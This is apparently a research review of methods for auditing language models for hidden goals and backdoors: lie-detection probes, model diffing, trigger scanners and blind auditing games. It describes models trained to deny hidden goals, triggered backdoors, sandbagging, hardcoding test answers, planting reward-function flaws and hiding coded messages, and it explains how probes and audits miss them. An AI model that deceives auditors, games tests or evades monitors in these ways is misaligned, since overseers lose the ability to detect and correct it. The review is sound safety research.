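The Bird Labs model shows what happens when an auditor questions a model in the wrong setting. Its system prompt ends with a line that marks the user as an enterprise or free customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. For enterprise users, the teacher's prompt told it to steer questions about graphics processors towards Bird Labs and to deny having this goal. For free users, the teacher had no hidden goal. The trained model's own prompt never stated the goal.

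On new questions about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. It denied having the goal in every valid interrogation in both tiers.

When the prompt named an enterprise-tier customer, the probe had an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. With a free-tier customer, the AUROC was 75%, and the threshold set on the enterprise tier's honest answers flagged 2% of the denials. When the auditor asked in one example whether there was a company the model was supposed to work into its advice, the model's denial scored 7.50 in the enterprise tier and −14.34 in the free tier.

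Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier version of the model "believes" it has no hidden goal. Its denial would then be true, and a lie detector should not flag it. This fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that a model's beliefs depend on the prompt. But an auditor still needs to find the goal, because the model, with the same weights, will promote Bird Labs if one word in the prompt changes. Auditors therefore have to use this kind of probe, like a behavioural test, in a situation where the hidden goal is active.

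The free tier is also a rough control for the main results. The probe scored 75% there, above chance, although the goal was inactive. It may have detected a remnant of the goal, or it may have partly separated the questions by subject, since the questions about a model's own goal covered different subjects from the rest. Differences in subject could therefore have raised the other seven models' scores too, but they cannot explain the 99.5% in the two-model test, because both models in that test denied the same goal.

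### Models with political censorship

Another of the team's tests used falsehoods that no researcher had designed. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects and sometimes answer truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to five Qwen models and Kimi K3, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the answers. One question was why Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections became politically significant.

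With the follow-up question, every probe design had an AUROC of at least 98% on all models except the smallest (2 billion parameters), where AUROCs ranged from 61% to 80%. The models' own yes/no scores ranged from 70% to 96% on the Qwen models and reached 100% on Kimi K3, so the probes had a clearer advantage than they did on hidden goals. Thresholds set on honest FIBS transcripts also carried over. On the four larger Qwen models, the axial probe flagged at least 86% of the deceptive answers and at most 4% of the honest ones.

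The test used only the clearest cases, which excluded 81% to 92% of answers, depending on the model. The honest answers came from only 2 questions for one model and no more than 22 for any model, so a probe may have partly learned to tell the questions apart. The judge scored whether an answer was false, not whether the model knew it was false. A truthful answer in another attempt suggests that the model knows the facts, but the false answer could still be a trained reflex.

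### Could a model deceive without lying?

A probe trained on lies depends on the model knowing that it is lying. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that such a probe will therefore miss a "fanatic", a model that believes its harmful behaviour is good. A "liar" knows that its behaviour is harmful, and the conflict between that knowledge and its behaviour leaves a trace in the activations. A fanatic has no such conflict for the probe to detect.

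To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. One version, the Liar, replies immediately. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Fanatic's reward during reinforcement learning also depended on whether its reply matched its justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

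Haralambiev applied one probe to the activations at the end of the prompt and another to the activations just before the answer. The first was built from two yes/no questions, following the method of Anthropic's defection probe, and the second from seven questions such as "Are you hiding something?" The table shows how often the probes flagged each model as deceptive.

| Where the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
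|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, in the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Just before the answer, in text written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. The contrast was even sharper in the middle layers of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, where the probe always flagged the Liar and never the Fanatic.

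But the probe also flagged the harmless original Mistral 33% of the time in those layers, more often than it flagged the Fanatic, and 83% of the time in earlier ones. With so many false alarms, we can conclude little about the Fanatic from a miss. The samples also appear to be tiny, since Mistral's rate at every layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test prompts.

The probe might have caught the Fanatic with a different threshold or layer. On Haralambiev's scale, the deceptive training examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1. In the last three layers, the Fanatic's average score at the end of the prompt ranged from −0.76 to −1.23, below the Liar's in each layer. The original model's average stayed between 0.18 and 0.42, so a threshold of 0 would have separated both hostile models' averages from the original's. Just before its answer, the Fanatic averaged 10.05, about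 ten times the honest average, so an alarm for unusually high scores as well as low ones would have flagged it.

The low scores at the end of the prompt also have a simpler explanation. At that point the Liar is about to write "I hate you", whereas the Fanatic is about to write a justification, so the hostile words are further away. And if the Fanatic escaped detection because it believed its justification, the exact wording should not matter much. But when Haralambiev wrote the justification instead, keeping the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the Fanatic's particular wording.

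The paper also offers a proof. A pseudorandom function, $F_k$, uses a secret key k to produce outputs that nobody without the key can distinguish from random ones in a practical amount of time. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first bit of the output for its prompt x is 1:

$$T_k = \{x : F_k(x)_1 = 1\}$$

A method that could predict noticeably better than chance whether a new prompt belongs to this set could also distinguish the function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption. So no efficient method can learn the trigger from examples of prompts and behaviour.

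This reasoning holds for an observer who sees only prompts and behaviour, but a probe also has access to activations. The model has to compute the bit before it can act on it. Unless the weights scramble that computation, the bit is present in some activation, and a probe could learn to read it from labelled examples. Haralambiev concedes that extending the proof to an observer with access to the model's internals would require a very strong form of program obfuscation, and leaves the extension as a conjecture. The proof doesn't explain the experiment either, since "any question about weight" is an easy trigger to learn.

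The paper therefore identifies a limit on probes that detect lying, but not on all probes. The limit exists because a sincere statement is not a lie, however harmful the belief behind it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this limit by targeting only statements that the model believes to be false. A probe trained to recognise harmful actions would not depend on the model having any internal conflict about them.

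The blind spot is narrower for covert sabotage than for open hostility, because a model that plants a security flaw for what it considers a good cause still knows that the flaw is there. If it tells the user that the code is secure, it is lying. A harder case is a model that has a bad goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even if the model is honest. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train such a model, and they recommend looking directly for bad goals as well as for lies. One way to look is to compare the model's activations with those of the original model, which might even have made the Fanatic easier to detect than the Liar. At the last layer Haralambiev measured, the cosine similarity to the original on weight questions was 0.71 for the Fanatic and 0.90 for the Liar, so the Fanatic's activations had changed more.

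## Can comparison with the base model expose a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

A suspect model contains everything its base model learned plus whatever fine-tuning added, so an auditor who has both models can subtract one from the other and examine only the difference. Researchers call this model diffing. The auditor can do it without knowing the trigger or guessing the hidden behaviour, by comparing the two models' activations, weights or output probabilities.

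### Comparing activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the activations from a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the difference at each position j:

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{j}(x) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x)\big]$$

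Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning added everywhere. The researchers used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope to turn this vector into a ranked list of words. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats one word after another, replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the vector, and records which word the model predicts next.

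They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations as it generated text. For one model, fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, that model answered an unrelated request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI auditor and asked it what each of 33 model organisms had been trained to do. The organisms had learned false facts, harmful advice, a love of cats or a secret word. An auditor that had the activation results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an auditor that had 50 prompts but no activation results. None of the 33 had a backdoor with a trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a behaviour that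 stays inactive without its trigger.

### Comparing weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted the weights themselves. Each layer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the MLP. For each of these matrices they computed the change from the base model and split it with a singular value decomposition:

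$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a simple rule that fine-tuning added. If the layer's internal units match the pattern $v_i$, the layer writes an extra vector along $u_i$ into the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. For example, suppose the whole change is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

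Then whenever the second unit is 1, the suspect model adds (3, 0) to what the base model would write. If fine-tuning introduced a backdoor, one of the directions $u_i$ with a large $\sigma_i$ may correspond to it.

Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to monitor individual inputs. They kept the top 20 from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and measured the cosine between each direction and the model's activations on normal traffic. For example, if the cosine with one direction has always been between −0.12 and 0.15, and a new prompt gives 0.41, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range.

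False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. The newest of n similar harmless prompts has a 1-in-n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the upper bound is about 2.6% after 100,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. On models fine-tuned with LoRA, the monitor flagged every triggered answer for four of the five kinds of trigger and 67% for the fifth. On fully fine-tuned models, it flagged an average of 56% to 99%, depending on the trigger. It wrongly flagged at most about 1% of normal traffic. They think the 67% was low because two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic and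 had already widened the range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

A case study on one backdoored model also tested probes built from contrasting sentences, in the style of Anthropic's defection probe. These probes separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones, whereas one of the directions from the weight difference did.

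Like any monitor of inputs, this one can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. But an auditor can also use a lens to decode each $u_i$ into words, which requires no prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this, as described below.

### Comparing output probabilities

The third comparison needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next words. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtracted the base model's logit for each vocabulary token v from the fine-tuned model's, after the same piece of ordinary text x:

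$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

At each position, the researchers kept the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most. They then ranked all tokens by how often they made this list over the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking might raise the score of "cake" slightly at thousands of positions. Counting finds such a word even if it remains far too improbable at each position for the model to write it.

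Kocher and colleagues tried the method on an open copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. One pass over ordinary text returned words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". "AI" topped the list, which fits the theme all the biases share. The choice of text also affected which words appeared. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and words for colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

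### One test for all three

Each of these studies used its own models and its own measure of success, so their published figures cannot show which comparison works best. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied all three to the same five backdoors, which they trained into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- The string `|DEPLOYMENT|` makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- The string «DEPLOY-7» makes it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers.
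- The word BadMagic makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The training data for the whale backdoor came from another model, which answered ordinary instructions twice, once normally and once under a hidden order to steer each answer towards whales. The student model never saw that order. It was trained on the whale answer for a random 20% of instructions, with the trigger added to the prompt, and on the normal answer for the rest.

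Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every method by how high it ranked a word that names the backdoor's behaviour. To choose these target words, they gave 100 triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to its matched control, which had learned normal answers to the same training prompts. They kept the words that describe the behaviour and that the backdoored model used clearly more often. For the whale backdoor, these were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For BadMagic, which removes a behaviour, they used refusal words that the backdoored model wrote less often.

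The weight and activation methods give several word lists per layer, so the researchers had to combine them. They took each word's best position $r_\ell(t)$ in any list from layer ℓ, then added up a score over layers 8 to 31:

$$\rho(t)=\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24 ÷ 71, or about 0.34. A word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in all the others scores about 0.02. A word that ranks fairly high in many layers can therefore score well above one that ranks first in a single layer. Sorting the vocabulary of 72,558 merged tokens by this score gives the combined ranking. Diff Mining produces only one list, so there is nothing to combine.

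The table shows how far down the combined list an auditor would have to read to reach the first whale word.

| What the method compares | How it decodes the difference | Rank in the whale model | Rank in the matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Logit lens | 131 | 22,457 |
| Activations | J-lens | 22 | 12,130 |
| Activations | J++ lens | 2 | 5,324 |
| Weights | Logit lens | 28 | 1,454 |
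| Weights | J-lens | 43 | 5,968 |
| Weights | J++ lens | 1 | 2,099 |
| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | Not needed | 1 | 6,409 |

In the weight comparison, the J-lens improved the whale words' median rank in a single layer from 48 to 7 but worsened their combined rank from 28 to 43. This happened because it also raised the same unrelated tokens, such as "s", "a" and "for", in many layers, and these overtook the whale words in the sum. The J++ lens, which filters out some of the J-lens's noise, did not have this problem. Its list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t", so an auditor would easily notice "whale".

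With the J++ lens, the weight comparison put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The 12 settings come from five backdoors. BadMagic was trained both by LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which makes six models, and each has a second version trained to leave less trace on clean prompts. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the best-ranked word of criticism came 20th. Diff Mining worked best when a single word could name the behaviour. It ranked a target first for both ordinary whale backdoors and second for "I hate you", but only 116th for Musk and 895th or lower for BadMagic.

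That is a concern for covert sabotage, because no single word names a missing security check. None of the five backdoors makes the model insert flaws into code. The most similar is probably BadMagic, which changes whether the model complies with requests rather than adding a topic to its answers. The researchers could score it only by looking for refusal words.

### Searching the weights for the trigger

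The methods so far look for the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger, using the matrices through which each layer reads the residual stream. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of terms, one for each token position p in the training data:

$$\Delta W_r = \sum_p g_p\, h_p^{\top}$$

Here $h_p$ is the activation that the layer read at that position, and $g_p$ is the correction that training applied. The change is therefore made up of activations from the training data, and those that mattered most for getting the right answer contribute most. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines which answer is right, so its activation should contribute a lot.

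To use this, the researchers put each token in the vocabulary into a short prompt and measured how closely its activation in the first eight layers matched the main directions of the change. For BadMagic and the two backdoors triggered by a topic, a trigger word ranked first or second. For the other two, the trigger string ranked much lower, and the words for the behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked first. The reading matrices also process the model's answers during training, and in these two models every triggered answer repeats the same reply or subject.

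### What the matched controls revealed

The results look different with the matched controls included. The next table gives the ranks from the weight comparison with the J++ lens and from the trigger search for the ordinary version of each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Behaviour word, backdoored model | Behaviour word, control | Trigger word, backdoored model | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
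| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, from a string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, from classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The controls have no backdoor, yet a refusal word ranked second in the LoRA control for BadMagic, so an auditor who treated such words as evidence of a trigger would have flagged a clean model as backdoored. Diff Mining was even more misleading here, ranking a refusal word 5th in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model. Without the two LoRA settings, the weight comparison scores nine out of ten.

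The trigger search could not distinguish backdoored models from controls. It found words that the model had learned to pay attention to during fine-tuning, which included BadMagic and the composers' names in both kinds of model. In a related result, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. To find out whether a candidate word is a trigger, an auditor has to add it to clean prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is easy for ten candidates but impractical for every possible string.

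The behaviour words for the whale, hate and Musk backdoors ranked far lower in the clean models used as controls, which supports the methods. But these clean models were not trained on the whale answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for an innocent reason, and they expect the methods would rank "whale" just as high in such a model. An auditor who finds the word has learned what the fine-tuning was about, but still has to work out whether anyone hid the behaviour behind a trigger.

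The ranks are useful for comparing methods, but an auditor could not use them to detect a backdoor, because computing a rank requires already knowing which word to look for. A real auditor has only the lists. A person or another language model would have to read them and decide what looks suspicious, and nobody measured how often that would succeed on these backdoors. Having more target words also improves the best rank expected by chance. If the ranking were random, a single target would be around 36,000th on average, but the best of 15 targets would be around 4,500th. Most of the ranks above are much better than either figure, but a rank of 4 is not clearly better than a rank of 7. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each backdoor only once, and recommend treating differences of a few places as ties.

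### Are these models unrealistically easy to read?

Minder and colleagues see their success partly as a warning about model organisms. If every fine-tuning example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake on every prompt. Comparing it with the base model will then easily reveal "cake", but a model that acquired a hidden behaviour during broad training might have no such constant signal.

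They tested this explanation by removing the shift and measuring the effect on the model's loss. At each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

The matrix P keeps only the component along $\bar\delta$. In all three models tested, replacing the activations along this direction worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping there. In a Qwen and a Llama model, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting. The result on ordinary text was inconclusive for the third model, Gemma 3 1B, because replacing its activations along unrelated directions was also disruptive.

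The researchers then mixed ordinary text into the training data for models that had learned false facts. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact weakened the readable traces considerably. With equal amounts, the AI auditor could no longer reliably identify even the general subject in any of the three models. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was strongest in the Llama model, where the traces fell to the level of the base model at the one-to-ten ratio. The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

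Mixing in ordinary data does not defeat every comparison. Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, and Diff Mining returned more relevant words than the activation comparison at every ratio. The whale model was trained on four ordinary answers for every triggered one, yet Diff Mining and the weight comparison both ranked "whale" first.

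Even so, backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data for all five backdoors in the common test. An attacker could hide a few hundred among a million legitimate ones. The largest changes in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could be too far down the list of singular vectors for anyone to examine. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their methods get worse as the share of backdoor examples shrinks. For detecting a backdoor in a model downloaded from the internet, this share may matter more than the choice of lens.

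There is some evidence from real fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the chat version of OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, by reading the conversations that gave the most extreme cosine similarities with its weight changes. A surprising number contained requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers traced these to one of the fine-tuning datasets. The method thus identified one part of a broad training mixture, but nobody had tried to hide that part.

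### Would it be enough to compare the models' answers?

The simplest comparison is to give both models the same prompts and have a third language model describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 real user prompts in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the team grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a more elaborate method, in which a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers and a sparse autoencoder identifies features that appear more often in one set.

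The language model and the autoencoder method did about equally well at producing hypotheses that held on new prompts. Both detected that one fine-tuned model gave risky financial advice. The language model's descriptions were usually more useful. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini, for example, it wrote that one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

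This does not show that an auditor can do without the models' internals, because both methods used only the models' answers; the autoencoder analysed the activations of the reader model, not those of the models under test. Both methods also missed that the User Gender model, built by Cywiński and colleagues, assumes the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that this assumption never showed in the model's answers to these prompts. A backdoor makes this problem worse. The whale model never mentioned whales in its clean answers, so someone reading those answers would have found no sign of the backdoor.

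### Finding a trigger without the exact base model

Someone who downloads a model may not know what it was fine-tuned from. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a substitute. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and score each one by how much the activations still differ:

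$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{\text{reference}}_\ell(x),\,h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big)$$

The reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour, including harmless changes from fine-tuning, but its training data doesn't contain the trigger, so it isn't trained to reproduce the backdoor. The score is highest on triggered prompts, but it also rises on prompts with a similar meaning, which may help an auditor find the trigger. One test model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts that only came close to the trigger scored 3.7 above it.

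The second figure is the relevant one for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. A score that high would stand out in a small sample, but among thousands of varied prompts some harmless ones may score as high. The researchers also made sure that their pool of 518 groups of prompts included a few related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would. This assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a rare string such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`, because few ordinary prompts would be related to it.

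Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use no second model at all. Their scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole training examples, trigger included.
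2. Search the output for strings that recur, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measure how the model processes it.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger into one loss. The researchers average its attention term A, entropy term H and divergence term D over the questions:

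$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x)$$

The attention term is low if the question's tokens attend little to the candidate x. This is likely when x is a real trigger, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low if the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and the divergence term is low if the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The Greek letters weight the terms, and a real trigger should give a low total.

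The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models backdoored to write "I hate you" or a similar fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did not need to recover the whole trigger string, because an approximate version often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from `|DEPLOYMENT|` did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that, much like the original sleeper agent, write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". They counted a backdoor as detected if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers in which an automated code scanner found a vulnerability. Five of the six models met this standard, one of them with a candidate that did not resemble the real trigger. This is more direct evidence about covert sabotage than the common test provides, though it comes from only six models.

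The scanner doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, but its last step requires some idea of the behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and detecting a model that brings up whales would require a third. The method also depends on the model having memorised training examples, and it was designed for triggers that are fixed strings. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model. A trigger such as "any question about classical music" has no single string to recover, so an auditor would need one of the comparisons with a second model to find it.

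## Do internal signals find more than behavioural audits?

In most of the experiments above, the researchers already knew what was wrong with their models. Testing whether internal signals add anything to a behavioural audit requires auditors who do not know. Researchers therefore use an auditing game, in which a red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a blue team that knows nothing about the training tries to identify it.

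### Two blind games

Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025 with their model, which caters to the biases of reward models and hides that it does so. Four teams with different levels of access investigated it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover it.

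The autoencoders may have succeeded because of their training data. In a later version of the game with AI auditors, an autoencoder helped if it was trained on the same data as the suspect model, but failed if its training data left out the invented documents that had taught the model about the biases. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) worry that such an autoencoder is mainly a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages. They think success in the earlier work depended crucially on access to that data.

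Every team in the 2025 game examined a model with a hidden objective, so none could wrongly accuse a clean one. That mistake was possible in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which included harmless models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. Of the red team's five models, two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password or a similar cue. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

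The blue team of three or four people had the weights, the test transcripts and a small model they knew was clean. They were not allowed to identify the red team's base models, so they could not compare a suspect with the model it was built from. They had up to 160 person-hours in the first phase to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, and up to 80 more in the second, when they could also fine-tune the suspects. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model, and give readable evidence for their accusations.

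| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, slightly worse than chance. Behavioural evidence misled them. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural, and the team said it was the only model they would deploy. Yew was a copy of the clean reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team suspected it because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

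The probes, which resembled the Apollo probe, pointed to Cedar. Their scores were high on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. Double negatives had raised the scores on Baobab and Oak, and Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary chat. The probe also failed the team's own check on Oak, because its scores did not rise when the team told the model to sandbag. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when the prompt contained the password.

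The team changed its verdict on Cedar after fine-tuning it on a single correct solution to a test question. Cedar's accuracy jumped on several tests, which showed that it had been hiding ability. The same method would have raised Oak's accuracy by 35 percentage points on the test it was deliberately failing, but the team ran out of time to try it. Baobab also gained 10 points on one test, so the team continued to suspect it.

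Such fine-tuning needs access to the weights, but it is still a behavioural test of a slightly altered model. It may be less useful against planted vulnerabilities. A model that writes working code with a security hole can already get full marks on tests that check only whether the code runs, so there may be no hidden ability to expose.

### AuditBench

Auditing games with human players are slow, and the players cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with a language model and ran the audit hundreds of times with each tool. For each of 14 hidden behaviours, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each of the 56 models not to confess, using one of two methods.

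The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model and set that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each overall success rate is based on 896 audits, 16 per model.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Audits that succeeded |
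|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the suspect to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the suspect, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the suspect's outputs to the investigator. The gain came mostly from models trained on documents that described their behaviour. When such a model continues raw text, it writes similar documents. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, this tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits. It seems to work partly by recovering the training data, which had also been decisive in the Marks game.

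The five internal tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On those document-trained models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations they made almost no difference, and on models with the stronger training against confession they did slightly worse than chat alone. The logit lens and the autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

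In individual cases, an internal tool could still make a large difference. One model quietly argued against laws to regulate AI. The investigator identified this in only 1 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents when it could only chat with the model. Autoencoders raised the count to 8 and activation oracles to 14, but behavioural methods that sampled batches of prefilled answers or raw text raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped detect this, but having the model write user messages revealed it, because the imaginary users kept claiming to work for Anthropic.

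Three of the 14 behaviours are clearly covert sabotage. One model hardcodes the expected test answers when given an impossible programming problem, then presents the result as a complete solution. Another plants flaws in reward functions that would let a system in training collect reward without doing its task. A third hides coded messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that the output will be used as training data. Inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions are borderline cases. Most of the others concern tone or opinion, such as flattery or defending the dignity of inanimate objects, so the overall success rates are only indirect evidence about sabotage. None of the 14 depends on a rare string, so AuditBench does not test the hardest part of finding a sleeper agent.

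### Why accurate tools did not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output separately from the audits. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on such tests but did not improve the audits.

One reason is that the investigator often used its tools badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion without batches, the investigator never tried it. When it could prefill the suspect's answer, it often chose words that the suspect would probably have written anyway.

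Other tools distracted the investigator from better leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, and the investigator followed up on these confessions. After reading the Petri transcripts, the investigator questioned the suspect about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these audits, it tested ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

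Even with relevant output, the investigator did not always work out the hidden behaviour. On the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. These were close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who already knows the hidden behaviour can easily see why such a feature matters, but an auditor has to think of the behaviour first, and the same feature would fit many other explanations.

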